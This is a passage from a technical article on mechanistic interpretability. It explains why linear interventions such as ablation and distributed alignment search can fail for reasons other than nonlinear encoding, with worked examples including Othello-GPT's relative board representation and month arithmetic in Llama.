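# Alternative explanations for failed linear interventions in neural networks

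## What does a linear intervention test, and in what ways can it fail?

A linear intervention is an experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. A researcher changes a network's internal activity only along one direction, or within one subspace, and observes the effect on the output. The aim is to learn whether the network uses some piece of information, such as the carry in an addition, and where in the network that information is represented.

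A linear intervention sometimes fails even though the network solves the task and a separate classifier can read the information from the same activity. The network may encode the information nonlinearly, in a form that no flat subspace captures. This is a common conclusion, but several other things can cause the same failure.

### Activations, layers and sites

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a running vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, the residual stream. The value of that vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Each layer adds to the stream, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the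 field:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention modules carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step) works on each position separately. An activation is a running sum, so several components can add the same information to it, and a later layer can restore what a researcher removed at an earlier one. The site is the layer and token position, or the set of layers and positions, where the researcher intervenes.

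A variable has a linear encoding at a site if it occupies a direction or flat subspace of the activations that a rotation can separate from the other variables, and a nonlinear encoding if the site holds it but no such subspace isolates it. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode every concept linearly; the weak version is that they encode at least some concepts linearly. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and list counterexamples to the strong one, so nonlinear encoding is a serious possibility whenever an intervention fails.

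### Probes

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a variable from activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. A nonlinear probe adds one or more nonlinear layers before the prediction. High accuracy shows that the variable is decodable, but later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may respond to a feature that correlates with the variable. A nonlinear probe may also compute the variable itself from other information in the activation. As a safeguard, the researcher can run a control task, which means training the same kind of probe on random labels and checking how much worse it does.

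An accurate linear probe may not find the direction the network uses, because many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted to a toy transformer by ordinary least squares decoded the target variable, but interventions along their directions failed, even with exhaustive data. Probes fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, largely worked once the researchers had used interventions to select among them. A failed intervention along a probe's direction may therefore mean only that the probe found the wrong direction.

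### Removing a direction

Ablation means removing a component, direction or subspace by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. To remove a single direction w of length one from an activation h, the researcher computes

h' = h − (h·w)w

The product h·w measures how far h extends along w. Subtracting that much of w from h gives a new activation h' with h'·w = 0 and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. To remove a subspace, the researcher does the same for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

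Amnesic probing builds a full test on this operation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applies it to BERT, an older language model, for properties such as fine-grained part of speech. The researchers first confirmed that a linear probe could read the part of speech with 90.0% accuracy. They then removed 45 directions, one per class, computed from class averages. Probe accuracy fell to 16.7%, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 65.4%. Removing 45 random directions instead left word-prediction accuracy at 93.9%. When they put the correct part-of-speech labels back in, performance recovered to 96.8%.

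The random control changed the conclusion for another removal method, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the directions it finds. Removing 765 directions this way cut word prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions cut it to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence about parts of speech.

Removing a component at a single layer of a transformer can also fail because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projected one direction out at all 80 layers of a language model, and most instances of the behaviour under study disappeared. Projecting out a random direction left the behaviour in place but changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other. Reporting such changes is useful for any null result because they show that the intervention affected the output.

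### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The other main kind of intervention starts from a high-level causal model, which represents the network's hypothesised algorithm as variables and arrows. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base activation with its value from the source run, and lets the network finish its computation. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model to predict the result.

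Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output true only if both are 1. Its internal state has two numbers:

h1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

h2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

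The output is true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. The high-level model has one variable for each input and joins them with "and". The first input lies along the direction w = (0.94, 0.34), which matches neither h1 nor h2 alone.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first variable changes the base to (1, 1). The high-level model then predicts true, although neither original input gives true. The base state's value along w is 0 and the source state's is 1, so the swap adds 1 × w to the base state.

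| State | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| Base with the source's value along w | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The linear intervention succeeds with the same direction for every pair of inputs. Ablation also works, because removing w from the state for (1, 1) produces the state for (0, 1) and changes the output to false.

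Suppose the researcher had swapped the raw number h1 instead. With this base and source, the output would also have been true, but only by luck. With the source (1, 1), the sum would have been −0.26 and the output false, contradicting the prediction. A researcher who looked only at individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

### Distributed alignment search

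In a real network nobody knows w in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for it by training. Write b for the activation on the base input and s for the activation on the source input. Let R be a matrix with k perpendicular rows of length one, which span the candidate subspace. The intervention replaces b with

b' = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here Rb and Rs are the coordinates of the two activations inside the subspace. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and keeps the rest of b. DAS freezes the network's weights and adjusts R by gradient descent over many pairs of inputs, to bring the output after the swap closer to the output that the high-level model predicts.

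R is part of an alignment map, the invertible function that transforms activations so that parts of them can be matched to variables. DAS restricts this map to rotations. Some restriction is necessary because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can fit any network to any algorithm.

Training sets the orientation of the subspace, but in the original method the researcher still chooses the high-level model, the site and the number of dimensions k, and each choice can decide the result. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They then tested two high-level models on this same network. When the model had one variable for the equality of each pair, DAS found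 a perfect alignment in the first layer, but the result was at chance in the third. When the model instead had a variable for the identity of the first object, the result was near chance in every layer.

### The score and its chance level

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts.

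What counts as a low score depends on the task and the pairs chosen. With two equally common outputs, an intervention unrelated to the variable scores about 0.50, which is the chance level in the matching task above. The baseline can be higher. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) describes another small "and" network, which behaves perfectly and has an IIA of 81.25% under an incorrect alignment. In this task, swapping one variable should change the output for only 4 of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so an intervention that did nothing would score 75%.

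One remedy, used in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), is to choose pairs so that the predicted output always differs from the original one. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged then scores zero. If the answer is a whole sequence of digits or symbols, random guessing also scores close to zero. So an IIA of 0.50 can be a complete failure in one experiment and a considerable success in another.

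Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a site rather than a chosen subspace, provides a second reference point. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two methods at the same sites and reports thousands of cases in which DAS was more accurate, with a median accuracy of 0.33 against 0.16 for whole-state patching. A trained subspace can evidently produce effects that patching the whole state does not, so successful interventions need checking as well as failed ones.

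### Two kinds of failure

Researchers report both ablations and swaps as having "failed", but the word covers two different results.

In the first kind of failure, the researcher removes a direction and the behaviour stays intact. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the network needs the information in that direction, at that site and on those inputs. It is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour even if the intact network does use the information.

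In the second case, the researcher swaps a subspace and the predicted output does not appear. The hypothesis here was more specific, namely that this subspace carries the variable and that the rest of the network uses its content as the high-level model specifies. If the output does not change, this suggests that the swap missed whatever determines it. If the output changes to something that matches neither the base output nor the predicted one, this suggests that the subspace matters but holds something else, or holds the variable mixed with other things. IIA counts both as misses, so researchers who report a low score should state which occurred.

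Neither result implies the other. A network with a spare copy of a variable can still perform the task after losing one copy, and still respond to certain swaps. An ablation can destroy the behaviour even when no swap succeeds, for instance because the direction also carries something else the task requires.

### The pattern that suggests nonlinear encoding

The argument for nonlinear encoding usually rests on three observations: the network solves the task, a probe decodes the variable, and the linear intervention fails. The first two seem to show that the network contains the information, so the only open question is how the network encodes it.

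*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies multi-digit addition in versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Linear probes recovered the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then prepared 64 held-out pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. A version of DAS that also learns how much of the activation to swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final one. It also did not reliably preserve the other digits. Replacing the full activations of eight tokens at one layer never produced the predicted answer.

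Dalton writes that distributed computation and nonlinear representation are both possible explanations, but that the results cannot distinguish them from a badly chosen location, a failure of optimisation or a wrong idea of what the model treats as a carry. Dalton therefore does not conclude that the carries are nonlinear. This caution seems right, especially because the full replacement also failed. That intervention transfers everything at the chosen positions, however the model encodes it, so a nonlinear encoding there could not by itself explain its failure. The carry may have been elsewhere, or the replacement may have brought along other content that disrupted the answer.

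The case for nonlinear encoding also depends on which kind of probe succeeds. In Dalton's case a linear probe succeeded, so some direction carries information about the variable, and a claim of nonlinear encoding would have to mean that the network relies on a different form of that information. The claim seems stronger when only a nonlinear probe succeeds, but this result can occur alongside a failed linear intervention even in a network with no nonlinear step before the output.

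For example, suppose a researcher believes that the small "and" network from the worked example first checks whether its two inputs are equal, and then outputs true if they are equal and the first one is 1. This algorithm also solves the task. The network's four possible states form the corners of a square, and the "equal" states lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the others. A linear probe classifies at most three of the four states correctly, while a small nonlinear probe classifies all four correctly.

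If we swap "equal" from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0), the hypothesis predicts true. Swapping the entire state gives −1.8, which means false, and swapping along the best single direction reaches only about −0.45, also false. No linear swap can succeed for this pair. The network stores its two inputs in two perpendicular directions and doesn't use their equality, yet all three observations hold and suggest that it encodes equality nonlinearly.

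### What the experiment assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this situation holist underdetermination. A hypothesis has testable consequences only together with other hypotheses and background beliefs, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them to give up. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic case for this view. The background beliefs include beliefs about how the measuring instruments work, and here the instrument is the search for a subspace.

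A linear intervention rests on at least seven assumptions. If all of them hold, the predicted effect should appear. If the effect does not appear, at least one assumption is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false | Mainly a problem for |
|---|---|---|
| The high-level model has the right variable and algorithm | The network responds to the swapped content in some other way than predicted | Swaps |
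| The site includes every position and layer that carries the variable | The untouched parts go on supplying the old value | Both |
| The network has computed the variable by the tested layer | The site holds the ingredients, and the variable has no subspace of its own yet | Swaps |
| There is no second copy | The remaining copy supports the old output | Ablations, and some swaps |
| Other components do not compensate | Later components restore part of the lost effect | Ablations |
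| The search is adequate | A suitable subspace exists, but the procedure misses it | Swaps; also ablations along a probe's direction |
| The encoding is linear | No flat subspace isolates the variable | Both |

Concluding that the encoding is nonlinear means choosing the explanation in the last row, which is justified only to the extent that evidence rules out the other six. Researchers increasingly acknowledge this limit when they report their own null results. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) states that an unsuccessful search rules out only the interventions tried and does not establish a distributed mechanism. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) adds that the failure of DAS to find a decomposition does not rule out overlapping or nonlinear representations.

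Some researchers have also tested the other explanations for a failed linear intervention. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks could repeat a sequence of symbols, but linear swaps almost never worked. Before calling the encoding nonlinear, they tried a second choice of variable, checked that their search could succeed on a comparable network, and built a nonlinear intervention that worked. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, an encoding that had seemed nonlinear turned out to be linear under a different choice of variable.

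The right-hand column of the table follows from what each experiment is expected to show. An ablation is expected only to reduce performance, so it is most likely to fail when something keeps performance up. Spare copies do this, and so does self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of the lost effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination when several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A mistaken algorithm matters less for an ablation, because the expected result does not specify how the network combines the variable with others.

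A swap tests whether the network produces one particular output. The predicted output depends on the whole high-level model, so the test can fail if the variable or the algorithm is wrong, or if the variable does not yet exist at the chosen layer. Self-repair should matter less, though it is still possible, because the swap inserts a kind of value that normally occurs in the network, so nothing is missing for the network to compensate for.

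A second copy of a variable can affect both experiments, but to different degrees. Suppose a network holds two copies of a true-or-false variable and treats it as true if either copy is true. Removing one copy changes nothing, so the ablation fails. Swapping "true" into one copy has the predicted effect on a base input where both copies are false, but swapping "false" into one copy has no effect where both are true. If the pairs are split evenly between these two cases, the IIA is 0.50, even though each copy may be encoded perfectly linearly.

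## Was the wrong variable tested?

Every linear intervention tests a variable that the researcher chose. If the network uses a different variable, the chosen one can look nonlinearly encoded even though every variable the network uses lies along a single direction, as equality did in the small "and" network.

The same thing happened with Othello-GPT, whose encoding of the board seemed nonlinear until researchers labelled the squares differently.

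### The network and the first result

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. A square's colour can therefore change many times, through moves made far from it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations only to predict the next move in Othello. The training data were move lists from 20 million games of random legal play. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for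 an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network but stayed near 26% on the untrained one.

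Li and colleagues edited this information to find out whether the network uses it. They adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed one chosen disc flipped, and repeated this at successive layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position with the edit, against 2.68 without it. The method even worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. They concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

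This evidence was stronger than the evidence for many later claims of nonlinear encoding. The network solved the task, only a nonlinear probe could read the board accurately, and an edit guided by that probe changed the output as predicted. However, the linear method that failed was probing, not swapping, and all the probes used the same three labels.

### The same board with different labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda writes that he expected networks to use linear representations but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence against that view in this case. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, thought the network had learned a nonlinear one.

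Nanda found the clue in a single layer 5 neuron. On odd-numbered moves it responded when one square was white and another was black, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the reverse. Because the players alternate, the neuron was responding to the same arrangement each time, with the opponent's disc on the first square and the current player's on the second. Nanda then trained linear probes separately on black's turns and white's turns. Each was almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other, so a single linear probe for black and white trained on all turns has to fit two opposite directions at once.

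*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the idea systematically. It used the original network's weights but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player to move. Linear probes with these labels reached about 99.5% accuracy in the later layers. With the old labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%.

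They also repeated the edits. To flip a disc, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, and to erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

| Average errors per position | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

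Adding a vector was at least as effective as the nonlinear edit. In hindsight, the relative labels are also the natural ones for this task. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network can compute them from which discs belong to the player to move, without representing which are black.

### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

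The algebra is short. For one occupied square, let

- c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white
- t = +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is
- m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent

Then c = m·t. Suppose that the network stores m and t along two perpendicular axes. The four possible states form the corners of a square:

| m | t | c = m·t | Disc |
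|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | white |

A linear probe computes a score a·m + b·t + d, with fixed weights a, b and d, and answers "black" if the score is positive. The two black states have scores of a + b + d and −a − b + d. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2d, must be too. The two white states have scores of a − b + d and −a + b + d. Both must be negative, but their sum is also 2d. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, so no straight line separates black from white. As in the "and" network, a linear probe can get at most three of the four states right. Least-squares regression does worse if the four states are equally common, because c is then uncorrelated with both m and t, and the best-fitting weights are zero.

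Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR): the disc is white if exactly one of m and t is negative.

A probe with one hidden layer solves the problem easily. Writing ReLU(x) for the function that returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise,

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

This gives 2 − 1 = 1 when m and t are equal and 0 − 1 = −1 when they differ. Two hidden units per square are therefore enough to compute black or white accurately from a linear code for m and t. Nanda conjectured that the original nonlinear probes had learned something like this. If so, that would also explain why the edit through the nonlinear probe succeeded. The probe's output depends on m, so gradient descent through the probe can move the activation along m, as the linear edit does directly.

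### What happens to a swap

The same mistake makes interchange interventions fail. Suppose a network outputs the colour of a square and the player to move, and again stores m and t on two axes. A researcher whose high-level causal model has colour and player as its variables tries to swap the colour. Under this model, the output should combine the source's colour with the base's player.

The most promising direction is the m axis. After the swap the network holds the source's m and the base's t, so it reports the colour

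m(source) · t(base) = c(source) · t(source) · t(base)

The product of the last two factors is +1 if the same player is to move in both inputs and −1 otherwise. The network therefore outputs the predicted colour only if the base and source have the same t.

| Base and source | Predicted effect on the colour | Actual effect of swapping m | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same player, same colour | none | none | yes |
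| Same player, different colour | changes | changes | yes |
| Different player, same colour | none | changes | no |
| Different player, different colour | changes | none | no |

If the four kinds of pair are equally common, the IIA for the m axis is 50%. An intervention that did nothing would score the same, by matching the first and third rows, so the researcher would probably conclude that the m axis is irrelevant. Using only pairs with different colours lowers the score for doing nothing to zero, but the m axis still scores 50%. A larger subspace doesn't help with the pairs in the last row, because m has the same value in both inputs and so neither activation contains the value required for the predicted output. Swapping both axes brings in the right colour together with the wrong player.

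Now suppose the researcher keeps the network, the direction and the inputs the same, but replaces colour with relative colour in the high-level model and computes the reported colour as m·t. The high-level model's prediction for a swap of m then matches the network's output on every pair, so the IIA is 100%.

The misses under the old model also follow a pattern, with a score of 100% when the same player is to move in both inputs and 0% when the players differ. It's therefore worth sorting the results of a failed swap by other task variables before rejecting linearity. A clean split like this suggests that the wrong variable was tested, whereas a poorly trained subspace would more likely produce misses in both groups.

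### Were Li and colleagues wrong?

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones, which is true of the measurements. No flat subspace isolates black from white across both players' turns, so Othello-GPT does encode this variable nonlinearly. But the broader claim that the board representation is inherently nonlinear is wrong, because the nonlinearity was in the relation between the researchers' labels and the network's variables.

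Since t·t = 1, the equation c = m·t can also be written m = c·t, so the algebra alone doesn't show which variables the network uses. A network that stored c and t linearly would make "mine" and "yours" look nonlinear. The evidence for m is that linear probes read it almost perfectly, adding its direction controls the predicted moves, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

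Some cases will be harder to decide. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. This could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be subjective.

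Claims of nonlinear encoding would mean very little if redefining the variable could always make the encoding linear. Two requirements limit how the variable can be redefined. The new variable must belong to an algorithm that solves the task, and swapping its value must produce the outputs that this algorithm predicts, including on inputs where the old hypothesis predicts something else. Relative colour meets the first requirement because it determines the legal moves. The edits in Othello-GPT are strong evidence that it meets the second, although they added a direction to the activation instead of swapping in values from another game.

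### Later work on the Othello results

The early linear black/white probes were right about 75% of the time, but this is not evidence that the network tracks flipped colours linearly. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a classifier can predict the board without computing any flips, using only simple summaries of the moves, such as which player had placed a disc on a square and how long ago. It reached an accuracy of 0.80 on black/white/empty, while a linear probe on the network's activations reached 0.74. With the relative labels, the same kind of summary gave 0.81 and the linear probe 0.99. Garg concludes that the network represents the effect of flips linearly in the relative encoding.

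*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, raises the related objection that the original study's nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves. The probes scored poorly on an untrained network, which is evidence against the extreme version of this objection, in which the probe works out the whole game from the list of moves. It doesn't rule out the milder version, in which the network computes m and t and the probe multiplies them.

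The linear result has held up in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and found almost the same gap, with about 75% accuracy for the old labels and 99.5% for the new ones in the later layers. They also trained smaller models. One with a single layer made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the relative board from it, but changing that information did not have the expected effect on its moves. So even when probes can read a relabelled variable, an intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses it.

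Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it encloses, and in another it removes the enclosed discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant, and adding their directions changed the predicted moves accordingly. In networks trained on two variants at once, directions found for one game steered play in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. The relative code is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one set of rules.

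Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, criticise the probing in both original studies. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and that a separate classifier for each square reveals nothing about how the network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and found linear maps that closely align the models' internal representations, which they regard as stronger evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. Their method does not compare black/white with mine/yours, so it does not settle which variable is right. The criticism also applies less to the edits, which tested how the directions affect the output.

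A high-level model can contain the right variable and still describe only part of the computation, and this is probably true even of relative colour in Othello-GPT. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of separate linear probes ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrives at the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes can read the full board. They suggest that it has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few empty squares remain.

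### Comparing rival causal models

Researchers can test directly whether they chose the wrong variable. They write down several high-level models that all solve the task, choose input pairs on which the models predict different outputs after a swap, and run the same linear search for each model. Each search has to use the same sites, permitted number of dimensions, amount of training data and number of random starts. Otherwise, one model may do better only because its search was more thorough. If another model succeeds where the original hypothesis failed, the failure was due to the hypothesis.

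Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, carried out a comparison of this kind on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to answer whether a price lies between two bounds, for example whether $3.50 lies between $1.30 and $8.55, and it did so correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound
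- two variables record whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound
- one variable holds the midpoint of the two bounds, and the algorithm compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the interval
- one variable holds the whole interval

For each algorithm, they ran a version of DAS that also learns the number of dimensions. They tested seven layers and several token positions, and kept the best of three runs. The first two algorithms reached an IIA at or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85. The other two peaked at about 0.72.

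A random rotation scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others. The first two closed the whole gap between a random rotation and the model's task accuracy, and the others closed about half of it. A researcher who had tested only the midpoint algorithm would have seen a score well above the baseline but clearly below the ceiling, and might have attributed the shortfall to a partly nonlinear encoding. The comparison offers a simpler explanation, that the model checks the bounds separately. It does not distinguish between the first two algorithms, but they are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first.

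Such a comparison can separate two hypotheses only on input pairs for which they predict different answers. Suppose the base has bounds of $2 and $6 and a price of $4, and the source has bounds of $5 and $9 and a price of $6. The answer to both is yes. Swapping in the source's value for "above the lower bound" leaves the base's answer at yes, since the price is above the lower bound in both. Swapping in the source's midpoint changes the base's midpoint from $4 to $7. The base price is then $3 from the midpoint, more than half the interval's width ($2), so the midpoint algorithm predicts no. Many other pairs would give the same prediction under both hypotheses. In the Othello example, this is true of every pair with the same player to move, so a test set drawn only from black's turns would have supported black/white and mine/yours equally.

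### Months that turn out to be sums

A recent study of a larger language model shows how much can depend on the inputs that separate two hypotheses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a natural hypothesis is that the model moves around this circle, adding modulo 12. The alternative is that it first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

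Llama combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the expected circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. They searched only within the five directions along which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a less prominent circle. At layer 18, probes trained on ordinary addition did decode the sum as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. Each circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace.

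Swaps within one task did not show whether the model computed the month directly or first computed a sum. DAS found a subspace for the output month just after layer 18, with an IIA of 100%, because any subspace that carries the sum also determines the month. The researchers needed inputs with the same month but different sums. Both 3 and 15 lead to March, so a month variable would have the same value for both. When they moved the relevant subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model produced different numbers for such inputs. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where a side effect added 100 to the answer, and patching never made it answer with a month. Moving the subspace from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February.

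This case only partly parallels Othello, since the linear swaps never failed. The search for one expected geometric form did fail, but a different variable explained the result without the need for a nonlinear code. The evidence for the sum also has a weak point, because the researchers had to scale the features up tenfold to steer the answers along the probes' directions. This suggests that these features alone may not fully control the later computation.

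### When the right variable is not on the list

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the name "what-then-where" for methods that start with a candidate algorithm and then search the activations for it. These methods can rule out candidates that someone has written down, but they cannot generate new ones. Before 2023, a researcher could have compared many algorithms for Othello that all track black and white discs. All of them would have failed, and the failures would have looked like mounting evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

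Researchers can find more candidate variables in several ways. Nanda found relative colour by studying what individual neurons respond to, without starting from a hypothesis about the board. Fitting a separate linear probe for each value of another variable, such as the player to move, would also have revealed it. If each probe works but the directions differ, the tested variable is probably a combination of two others. Symmetries of the task can also suggest candidates, because the network can ignore any distinction that never affects the correct output.

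Another approach derives candidates from the network's behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a surrogate analysis to break language models' decisions down into cues, such as the difference between two numbers and the difference between their units. It then uses DAS to test whether these cues are present in the activations and affect the answer. Sometimes no single algorithm fits, so *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats IIA as a matter of degree and combines several causal models into a more accurate one.

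Some useful variables are hard to guess even for someone who knows the task well. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also has a linear direction for whether a disc was flipped on the current move. Subtracting this direction for a disc that had just been flipped reduced the errors, measured against the altered board, from 1.69 to 0.49. A program that updates the board after every move would use this variable, but a transformer doesn't process the game that way, and the researchers had not expected to find it.

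Changing the variable does not always help. Csordás and colleagues tried a second variable in their recurrent networks, and that also failed. This made a wrong variable a less likely explanation in that case, though they had tested only two.

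## Was the information spread over several positions or layers?

A linear intervention can target the right variable but change it in only one of the many places where the network stores it. A transformer has a separate activation for each token position at each layer, and most linear interventions edit just one of them. Later layers then combine the edited value with the old values that remain elsewhere.

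### How the old value returns

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and a researcher changes a variable in the activation at position 6 after layer 8. In most language models, attention carries information only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The old value can still reach the output by several routes:

- Positions 1 to 5 may hold it too, and they stay exactly as they were, because nothing from position 6 can reach them.
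- Positions 7 to 10 may have received it from position 6 in the first eight layers, before the edit.
- In layer 9, attention adds information from positions 1 to 5 to the edited activation itself.
- The network predicts the next token at position 10. Attention there can draw on all ten positions in layer 9, and nine of them are unedited.

A small calculation shows how completely this can defeat a linear intervention. Suppose several positions each hold the variable along one direction, with the value +1 on the base input and −1 on the source input. A later layer adds these values up, using weights that sum to 1, and the output depends on whether the total is positive or negative. The researcher swaps the value at some of the positions. If the weights of those positions add up to W, the new total is

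(1 − W) − W = 1 − 2W

The output changes only if the swapped positions carry more than half of the total weight. With ten equally weighted positions, swapping one lowers the total from 1 to 0.8, which is still positive. All ten single-position swaps therefore fail, even though the encoding at each position is linear and a linear probe could read it without error. Ablating a single position also fails, because setting one value to zero leaves a total of 0.9. The researcher has to swap at least six positions at once to change the output.

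The positions in this example hold copies of the same value, but in other cases positions hold different parts of a value. If one token carries the tens digit of a number and another carries the units digit, swapping the tens digit of 17 into 42 gives 12, which matches neither input. A failed swap tends to leave the base output unchanged when the positions hold copies and to produce a third answer when they hold parts.

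### A task spread over the examples in a prompt

The clearest recent case concerns in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, using eight tasks such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it or giving its antonym. Each prompt contained five example inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input for the model to answer.

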